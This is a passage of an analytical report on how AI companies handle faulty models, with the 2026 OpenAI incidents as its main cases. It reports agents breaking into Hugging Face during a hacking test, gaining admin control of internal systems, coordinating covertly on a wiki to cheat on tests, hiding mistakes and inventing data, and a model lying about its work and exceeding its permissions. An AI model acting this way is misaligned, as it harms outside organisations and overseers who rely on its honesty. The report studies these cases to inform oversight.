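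X argued that limiting the feature to paying subscribers would help it hold abusers to account. The argument has some merit, because a payment leaves a record of who made a picture. But X could have switched the feature off for everyone, as Google did with Gemini, and a pause would have cost it little. X kept selling access while the fault remained. On 14 January it announced that it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. It also promised to block such pictures in places where they are illegal.

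Regulators had applied pressure in the meantime. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. Malaysia restored access later that month and Indonesia at the start of February, after X had introduced or promised safeguards. X also removed about 3,500 posts and more than 600 accounts after a warning from the Indian government. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission and California's attorney general also opened investigations.

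The order of events suggests that governments brought about the wider restriction, although public anger was growing at the same time. The restriction was incomplete. When Reuters reporters tested Grok afterwards, it still made sexualised pictures of people they had described as unwilling. Grok stayed on sale, as it had in July 2025, when xAI corrected its instructions after a series of antisemitic posts.

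### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability and were looking for the answers. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test to measure what the models could do. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to the court filing described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets.

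An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to sell did most of the damage. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just put on sale.

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others on an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, OpenAI found that they had gained administrator control of it. The company made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the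 next day and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

Stopping the June test would not by itself have prevented the break-in, which came from tests that OpenAI started afterwards. Pausing all such tests until someone understood the message board might have prevented it. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the board or grasp its importance, although other staff had seen it. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the report more harshly, as evidence that a team saw the behaviour more than once and chose not to intervene or tell its superiors. OpenAI does not say why the information went no further. Some GM employees similarly understood the danger of the company's ignition switch years before the people who decided on recalls did.

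On 19 July an alert about the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network finally led the company to stop the test. On 20 July it connected the activity to the break-in, and on 21 July it announced that it was responsible.

OpenAI disclosed this quickly, but it could hardly have stayed silent. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, and its investigators had already found the address of an OpenAI system in their records.

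### What OpenAI shut down and what it kept selling

By 23 July OpenAI had shut down its work with the research model and its close relatives, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July. OpenAI (2026) said it had encrypted the model and barred its researchers from using it. The company also paused one stage of training for its newest commercial models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

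OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol on sale. In late August, it was still the most capable model OpenAI offered commercial customers, according to 鲍 in *OpenAI发布技术报告*. OpenAI argued that the commercial version was different in practice because customers use it with safeguards that the test had left out. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and software, a model's tendency to attack the surrounding computer systems fell more than a hundredfold. The result comes from OpenAI alone, and a hundredfold reduction does not eliminate the risk. But few customers give a model hacking tasks that may be impossible to solve, so keeping GPT-5.6 Sol on sale was probably reasonable.

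OpenAI thus withdrew the research model, which earned nothing, and kept the one that earned money. The research model also caused most of the harm, so a company worried only about safety might have done the same. The choice therefore does not show how much revenue mattered. The pause in training is better evidence that OpenAI would accept a loss, because the pause delayed products it planned to sell.

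Customers did not seem to mind the news, since OpenAI's sales jumped that summer after it launched GPT-5.6. The agents had harmed another company, so GPT-5.6's customers had no direct reason to leave.

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. According to their statement of scope, reproduced by beSpacific (2026), three people worked at OpenAI over six days and looked mainly at the period from 7 to 13 July. The review did not cover the warnings in May and June, the later attack on OpenAI's own network or the company's handling of the incident. It can therefore support OpenAI's account of what the agents did, but not of what managers knew. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan (*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, 2026) that groups like METR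 depend on the companies they investigate for continued access.

### The June incident that became public in September

Other OpenAI agents had been using a nearly abandoned German programming wiki as a message board to swap tips for cheating on tests. Willison dates their first posts to 24 May. A moderator began deleting the posts on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June and stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst of activity on 1 and 2 July.

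OpenAI acknowledged the incident on Saturday 5 September, after Reuters had reported it. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) says OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to say nothing. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff, but this does not address the claim about executives.

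OpenAI may have known much earlier. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers who studied the wiki, found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from web addresses linked to OpenAI. They inferred that staff had found the agents and shut them down. If so, OpenAI waited almost eleven weeks to say anything, and it had another warning before the Hugging Face break-in. But the agents might instead have stopped because their training run ended. The burst in July shows that nobody had dealt with the cause.

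OpenAI gave a reason for treating the two incidents differently. According to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure*, the company normally treated unexpected model behaviour as a research finding to describe later in its papers, but disclosed the Hugging Face break-in at once because it had harmed another organisation. The wiki's moderators also had to clean up after the agents, though the harm to them was far smaller. The distinction makes some sense, since AI companies constantly see odd behaviour in training and could not announce every example. But it also lets the company delay telling the public about a fault by classing it as a research finding. GM's engineers made a similar choice when they classed stalling as a matter of customer satisfaction.

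Nolan reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. The European Union requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. But the EU's code covers security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category neatly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki from OpenAI, but would not say when.

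More disclosures followed. The table gives the dates on which the main OpenAI incidents became public.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI made it public |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 21 July |
| Message board and attacks on OpenAI's own systems | May to July 2026 | August |
| Agents on the German wiki | 24 May to 2 July 2026 | 5 September |
| Six further cases, including a model that invented missing data | From October 2025 | 16 September |
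| Agents sending training and test data to outside services | Before the new safeguards | 25 September |

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in one of the six cases, models tried to hide mistakes and made up historical figures during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is more relevant to customers than a break-in during a hacking test, because a business may rely on the model for this kind of work. OpenAI had been selling GPT-5.6 Sol for about two months when it described the behaviour. The disclosure doesn't show how often the commercial version did the same.

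Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations and was still reviewing its models' past activity.

OpenAI now promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. It sets no deadline for complex cases, which will usually be those that involve outside organisations. The break-in at Hugging Face and the wiki incident would probably both have counted as complex. OpenAI also decides how to classify each case, just as GM could decide when its five-day deadline began. Employees who disagree can appeal to senior leaders, but according to accounts given to Reuters, the pressure to keep quiet about the wiki came from executives.

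### The three dismissed researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an internal investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported.

The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was part of his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages to staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

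OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. Companies have legitimate secrets, and an employee who is right about a danger can still disclose too much. The public accounts also do not show that the dispute concerned the Hugging Face break-in or the wiki. Still, the dismissals may lead to fewer faults becoming known. Employees who spoke anonymously to Reuters helped make the wiki incident public, and others may now decide that speaking to reporters is too risky.

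### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September, subpoenaed it on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. The complaint accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading people about its safety practices. The state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The warnings of May and June help the state's case, and OpenAI's own report is the main public source for them.

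*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's detailed reports and stronger safeguards. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed similar incidents by August. Pusateri's defense does not answer the claim that OpenAI ignored specific warnings, but it raises the question of whether a company that publishes more will also face more lawsuits, as Ben-Shahar's model of recalls predicts.

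The state is seeking up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial arm. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of about 80 incidents, the penalty would be $400,000, or what OpenAI earned in about five minutes in the third quarter. A court could count many more violations, such as one for each person misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes in its practices, either of which could cost the company far more.

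### What the responses have in common

| Case | Earliest known warning | First public account by the company | First restriction | Model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot | User complaint, November 2022 | 15 February 2023 | Shorter conversations, 17 February | In service |
| Gemini pictures | Users' posts, about 20 February 2024 | 21 February | No pictures of people, 22 February | In service without the feature until August |
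| Grok pictures | Users' posts, late December 2025 | Early January 2026 | Subscribers only on X, 9 January; limits for all, 14 January | In service |
| Hugging Face: research model | Staff observations, late May 2026 | 21 July | All use stopped by 25 July, apart from one version found later | Shut down |
| Hugging Face: GPT-5.6 Sol | As above | 21 July | Hacking test stopped, 19 July | On sale |
| German wiki | Possibly June 2026 | 5 September | None announced | Unclear |

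No company in these cases took a whole commercial model off the market. The companies restricted features or uses, and the only model they withdrew had no customers. Outside pressure usually made them act sooner. Journalists, users or regulators had publicized the faults before Microsoft, Google and xAI imposed their first restrictions, and before OpenAI acknowledged the wiki incident.

Restricting a feature is often the right response. Gemini's fault was in its pictures of people, so withdrawing its text answers would have protected nobody. Google and Microsoft also acted within days, much faster than the carmakers or Boeing. Comparing Google with xAI is more informative, because each could have switched off a single feature at a small cost. Google did so when its pictures embarrassed the company. xAI's pictures did serious harm, mostly to people who had not asked for them, but xAI at first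 only restricted the feature to paying customers.

This fits the idea that companies delay longest when customers enjoy the fault and it harms someone else. It could also reflect a difference between two companies, one of which had a reputation for caution to protect. OpenAI's conduct also varied within a single year. It kept the wiki incident quiet over the summer, but in late September it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

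### Incidents that never became public

This comparison can include only incidents that someone has revealed. California's complaint gives a rare measure of how many are missing. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to over 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests, and that the company had made only 27 of them public, or about a third. The undisclosed incidents may have been milder on average, since the worst would have been hardest to hide, but the wiki incident shows that OpenAI did not always publish early even when outsiders were affected.

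Some kinds of incident are also easier to detect than others. Hugging Face's security team noticed the intruders. The agents on the German wiki wrote on public pages, and about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Sexualised pictures on X appeared in public replies. Harm in a private conversation leaves no such trace, which is one reason the effects of GPT-4o's flattery took months to emerge.

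Missing cases could bias the picture in either direction. When a company finds a fault early and fixes it before anyone notices, its prompt response goes uncounted, which makes companies look slower than they are. Delays also go uncounted if companies keep faults secret for good, and this makes them look more honest than they are. Comparisons between companies are especially unreliable because OpenAI has published long reports and answered a subpoena, so a rival with just as many incidents that had done neither would appear to have a better record.

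## The cost of patching, retraining and withdrawing a model

AI companies usually respond to a fault with the cheapest repair that might work, and turn to a more expensive one only if that fails. OpenAI, for example, changed GPT-4o's system prompt before it began the rollback. Adding a sentence to a system prompt takes a few hours of staff time, while retraining a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

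Trying the cheap repair first is often sensible even when it will probably fail. Suppose retraining would cost $300 million, and writing and testing a new instruction takes a day. In the earlier example, a real fault did $200 million of harm a week, so a day's delay costs society about $29 million. Trying the instruction first is worthwhile if it has more than about a 10% chance of working. For a company that pays for only a quarter of the harm, a 2.4% chance is enough.

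This reasoning assumes that the company can tell whether the repair worked. Suppose 30% of new instructions remove the fault, and the company's test passes all of those and a fifth of those that don't. Out of 100 attempts, 44 would pass the test, but nearly a third of those (14) would leave the fault in place, and the company would stop looking too early.

### Six repairs compared

Companies publish almost nothing about what individual repairs cost. The times below come mostly from single cases, and the retraining time is a guess.

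| Repair | Time needed | Cost to the company | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Hours | Staff time | Little, unless the wording has side effects |
| Safety classifier | Under three weeks for Fable 5 | Unpublished, and it continues with every request | Some harmless requests |
| Small amount of extra training | Minutes to run, days to find a good method | About $1,200 per fault in small models; unpublished for leading ones | Possibly skills that nobody tested |
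| Rollback | About a day for GPT-4o | Little beyond keeping the old version ready | Improvements made since that version |
| Retraining | Months | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Nothing, if the new model is as good |
| Withdrawal | Hours | Up to about $15 million a day for Fable 5 | The whole model |

Lucas Hansen of the non-profit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that a new system prompt can alter a model's behaviour quickly without a full update. The developer can check the result by asking the same questions with and without the change. But training still shapes the answers. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that when the New York Times tested Grok after several changes to its instructions, more than half of its answers had moved to the right, but it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

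A developer that adds a safety classifier has to measure how many harmful requests it misses and how many harmless ones it blocks, as Anthropic found with Fable 5. The classifier also uses computing power for as long as it runs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If half of that went on answering customers, and a classifier raised that half by 1%, the classifier would cost about $50 million a quarter. Both percentages are guesses, but they show how running a classifier could be expensive even if installing it is cheap.

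Extra training changes a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers. The best public figures on its cost come from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents tried to repair faults in small open models. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one specialised chip, and the agents made roughly 150 scored attempts per fault. At a rental price of no more than $3 an hour, the training would cost at most $225. Five agents working for up to 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each, would add at most about $960. The total of about $1,200, which excludes the cost of testing, is what Chen and colleagues would pay one human researcher for eight hours.

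These models had only two to seven billion weights, and the same work on a leading model would cost far more. Extra training can also damage other abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly worsened a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, but their statistical check could have missed a small loss, and they did not test other skills.

A rollback needs no new training. The developer should still run the same tests on the old version before restoring it, because the GPT-4o version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic.

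### What it costs to train a model again

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million went to the final training runs that produced released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, and unreleased models. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, also spent less than a quarter of their research computing budgets on final runs.

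A company that knows what caused a fault in a model can correct the data or the training method and repeat the final training run, which avoids most of the cost of the original research. If the cause is unknown, the company must first find it, which may take many experiments. Repeating the run without that knowledge could reproduce the fault.

Newer figures point to higher costs per run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, using data up to July 2026, estimates that the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars in hardware and energy, about ten times as much as training GPT-4. An older Epoch AI study found that research staff made up 29% to 49% of total training costs, so a run with $500 million of computing might cost $700 million to $1 billion overall.

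All these figures are estimates, because companies seldom disclose the cost of a training run. Denain and Wu had to assume how efficiently MiniMax and Z.ai used their chips and what they paid to rent them. For one MiniMax video model, they gave a plausible range of $5 million to $51 million.

The largest companies could afford to retrain a model. Anthropic's revenue was about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so a $500 million training run would cost less than three days' revenue. The delay is a bigger obstacle. Training occupies computers that the company wants for its next model, and OpenAI took more than three months to replace the restored GPT-4o with GPT-5. If the faulty model stayed offline that long, the lost sales could easily exceed the cost of training. A patch is valuable even when the company has decided to retrain, because it can reduce the harm during the wait.

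### xAI's repair of Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The repair is unusually well documented because xAI explained which instructions it blamed and published the new ones.

xAI had already changed Grok's instructions a few days earlier. Over the 4 July weekend it told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. Then, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code that feeds instructions to Grok brought back some old ones by mistake, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

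xAI noticed the replies the next morning. To find the cause, its staff ran ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and seeing how the answers change. They blamed three passages. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending people. Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. Together these led Grok to echo extremist posts instead of challenging them.

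The update had been live for 16 hours when xAI disabled the chatbot's replies. The company then removed the old code, rebuilt the system around it, and published an apology and explanation late on Friday 11 July. It did not have to retrain anything, and it stopped the fault within a day of noticing it.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes the instructions as revised in the repair, which still encouraged politically incorrect claims if Grok could substantiate them with evidence. xAI had not blamed that instruction, and it may have been harmless, but Engadget's account of the company's statement gives no test results that would let outsiders judge.

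Within a week, a related fault appeared in a newer model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web, found the jokes about the earlier incident and answered "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Elon Musk had said. Willison (2025) records that on 15 July xAI added an instruction telling Grok 4 to reason independently of Musk and the company, and another telling it not to trust web sources about its identity. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to the second instruction, presumably because the original wording had left a gap. According to The Decoder, the company also said it intended to correct the searches for Musk's views in the model itself.

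Grok's answers favoured Musk again in November 2025, this time by telling users that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed users for manipulating the chatbot. It is unclear whether the July instruction was still in force.

Grok's instructions had also caused problems before July. In February, xAI's prompt told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, an unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. A company can repair or break a prompt in an afternoon, and xAI seems to have tested its changes too little before making them.

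Czopek notes that Grok's training data probably also played a part. Other chatbots can follow an instruction to be blunt without praising Hitler. Deleting the three passages removed the trigger but not the model's underlying tendency.

### What a little extra training removes

Experiments on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to do one narrow thing badly makes it behave badly in general, help show what such a tendency might consist of. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to some unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

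Wang and colleagues then tried to reverse the misalignment by giving the model 120 examples of secure code, 2% of the number of examples that had caused the problem. Malicious answers to their 44 test questions fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. When they instead used correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, 0.5% of answers were still malicious.

This is encouraging for anyone hoping to patch a model, but those figures overstate how complete the repair was. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour remained above their original level even after about five times as much training. The model trained on health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that the unrelated examples had mainly suppressed the spread of the fault without undoing the fault itself.

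They also found a possible mechanism in GPT-4o, where some internal patterns correspond to types of character. The pattern that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour was active mainly on text by morally dubious characters. The model had probably learned these characters during its original training, and the insecure code made one of them more prominent. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four openly released models. Turning down a single pattern brought misaligned models almost back to normal, while turning one up made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They traced the patterns to web text about villains and domination. If that is right, a patch can make such a character less likely to appear, but removing it would mean changing the original training data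 and repeating most of the training.

Suppressed behaviour may also come back with further training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two earlier attempts to penalise these patterns during training. One stopped working on the second pass through the data, and the other failed because the model learned a different internal representation of the same trait. A stricter method, which blocked the pattern entirely, kept working through a second pass. If a company keeps updating a model after patching it, each update could weaken the patch.

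The standard test can also miss a fault that appears in other settings. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real programming problems, which made models more likely to deceive, invent facts and sabotage oversight. One such model gave no malicious answers to the 44 questions, so a developer that relied on conversational questions would have passed it.

### Repairs by AI agents in August 2026

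Chen and colleagues tested patching on a wider range of faults, choosing ten that researchers can already measure, including deception, flattery, invented facts and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel, proposing training methods and checking the results on three to five tests. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

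The best methods reduced all ten faults. The improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger, and it mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. For the seven faults on which 28 experienced researchers offered ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, though the researchers had no chance to revise theirs.

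Patching can reduce a fault without removing it. When Chen and colleagues compared versions of their set-up in runs on flattery, the full version closed only 23% to 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. They also found that improving a model on one test did not produce a repair that worked on others. A company that adjusts a model until it passes the test that revealed the fault may therefore have fixed little else.

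Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Human engineers under pressure to restore a product could do the same without meaning to, by trying patches until one passes. The more patches they try, the more likely it is that the one that passes did so by luck, so a test that nobody used to choose the patch is very valuable.

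The method also showed promise on an early version of Opus 4.8, a commercial model, that had not yet received most of Anthropic's safety training. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on it for about 60 hours and, using about 2,400 examples, raised its score on the ten faults to 65%, close to the 72% of the version that Anthropic released. Because repairing one fault can worsen another, the agent had to address all ten together. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training. Agents also cannot improve a score for a fault that nobody knows how to measure.

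### How a cheap patch can end the search for a cause

A patch is the proportionate response when the fault is narrow, the developer knows what triggers it, and new tests confirm that it is gone. The case of Grok's three passages came close to meeting these conditions. Withdrawing Grok for months to rebuild it would have cost far more and might have achieved nothing, since xAI had no better explanation to guide the work. The Fable 5 classifier can be defended on the same grounds because it addressed a known method of attack.

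A patch that removes most of the harm can also remove most of the company's reason to find the cause. In the earlier example, a fault does $200 million of harm a week, and the company pays for a quarter of it. If the model stays on sale for another six months, the company would pay $1.3 billion, so it would spend $300 million to find and remove the cause. If a nearly free patch prevents 90% of the harm, the company would pay only $130 million, which is less than the repair costs. Society would still bear $520 million of harm, so it would be better off with the repair.

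The patch is still an improvement because it prevents $4.7 billion of harm in those six months, but the remaining harm may be harder to see than the original fault. Once users stop complaining and the test passes, managers can treat the matter as closed, much as FDA officials did after the Vioxx label change. If the test measured only the visible part of the fault, the patch may have prevented much less than 90% of the harm, and nobody would have a reason to check.

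The cost of retraining is a weaker objection because companies replace their models often. A developer can patch the current model and correct the cause of the fault in the next one, which it would pay to train anyway. The additional cost is then mostly the investigation. But the next model will inherit the fault if the developer uses the same data and rewards, so the investigation has to finish before the new training run begins. If the company waits for the fault to reappear, removing it will cost more.

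## When AI companies held models back

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of a new model because of how it behaved, and Anthropic postponed a training run and several product launches. These decisions are the best evidence that companies do not always give in to commercial pressure. But customers did not yet have these models, so the decisions are weaker evidence that a company would withdraw a model already on sale.

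### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The report drew partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", CBS News reported. According to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), the model had become worse at being honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It had also become worse at staying within its permissions, continuing tasks without asking and sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

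Jain described the decision as a trade-off. OpenAI was also trying to make its models less lazy, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in that respect. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but also more likely to ignore one that someone put there deliberately.

OpenAI's customers lost little when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the news (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). All three stayed on sale, and by mid-November the testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI therefore gave up perhaps seven weeks of sales of one upgrade in a rapid series.

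Customers would also have noticed these faults. A business that lets an AI agent work in its accounts needs to know what the agent has done, so selling GPT-6.1 Astra might have cost OpenAI more than it earned. But OpenAI could still have released the model, as it had released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite its testers' unease. After that update, it promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and it did so with GPT-6.1 Astra.

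### Anthropic's two pauses

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced two measures that some headlines conflated. The first was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining the company's next model. Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. Amodei wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. No incident prompted the delay, and it did not affect models already on sale, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

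The second measure was a pause in the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei said the classifiers that block misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

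Anthropic had paused work before, but in response to incidents. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks in the summer after its agents took unauthorised actions. It also suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

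Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But by a rough estimate, the delay would defer only about $630 million of revenue, less than 4% of Anthropic's third-quarter total, if the next model sold as well as Fable 5, at about $15 million a day. The pause in releases could cost more, depending on how long Anthropic takes to improve its classifiers.

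The pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2*. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates it.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop its successors. Lifland estimates that keeping this promise throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they share its assumptions.

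The value of the delay also depends on how Anthropic uses the time, not just on how many days it lasts. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). If this work makes the next model safer, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it.

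Nothing obliges Anthropic to repeat the November delay, which went further than its current policy requires. The Next Web reports that in February 2026 the company dropped a 2023 pledge never to train a model without adequate safety measures already in place. The new policy commits it only to matching its competitors' safety efforts.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On the same day as Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

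An agreement of this kind could help with the problem in the two-firm game, where each company would act if it knew the other would. But OpenAI gives up nothing under the proposal until its rivals accept it, whereas it lost sales by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra.

The companies would also need a way to measure their models' ability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to cooperate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan also warned that limits on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

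Perplexity would not help in deciding whether to withdraw a misbehaving model. A model can predict text very well and still deceive its users, so limits on perplexity would not have revealed the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Why restraint is easier before release

In the earlier worked example, a firm kept selling a possibly faulty model because withdrawal would cost $360 million and save only $100 million in payments for harm. Suppose the firm finds the same possible fault in a new model before launch. Its old model, which lacks the fault, stays on sale, and the new one would have added $10 million a week to its margin. Holding the new model back for four weeks costs $40 million, which is less than the $100 million in payments for harm, so the firm waits. It would still wait if it lost some customers to a rival's newer product, as long as it lost fewer than 2% of them.

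A company has less to lose by holding a model back than by withdrawing it after launch. Customers have not yet built anything on an unreleased model, so holding it back does not break their products. The model has not harmed any users, so admitting a fault gives nobody a legal claim. Companies also release new models so often that a repaired version may be ready within weeks.

A company can hold back a model before launch by doing nothing. Once the model is on sale, it stays there until someone decides to remove it, so managers who are unsure can leave it on sale by waiting.

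OpenAI's treatment of two models in the same month fits this explanation. It disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had shown deception during training but kept selling the model. Two weeks later, it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of deception. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-6.1 Astra may have been worse than the commercial version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the companies stood to gain

Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement, according to Nolan. The company had listed on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Its shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before the announcement (Parekh, 2026, *AI*, citing Reuters).

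Investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss, but the price rise does not show that they liked it, because other news was affecting the shares. Rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, and Amodei's statement that no security incident had caused the delay may have reassured investors.

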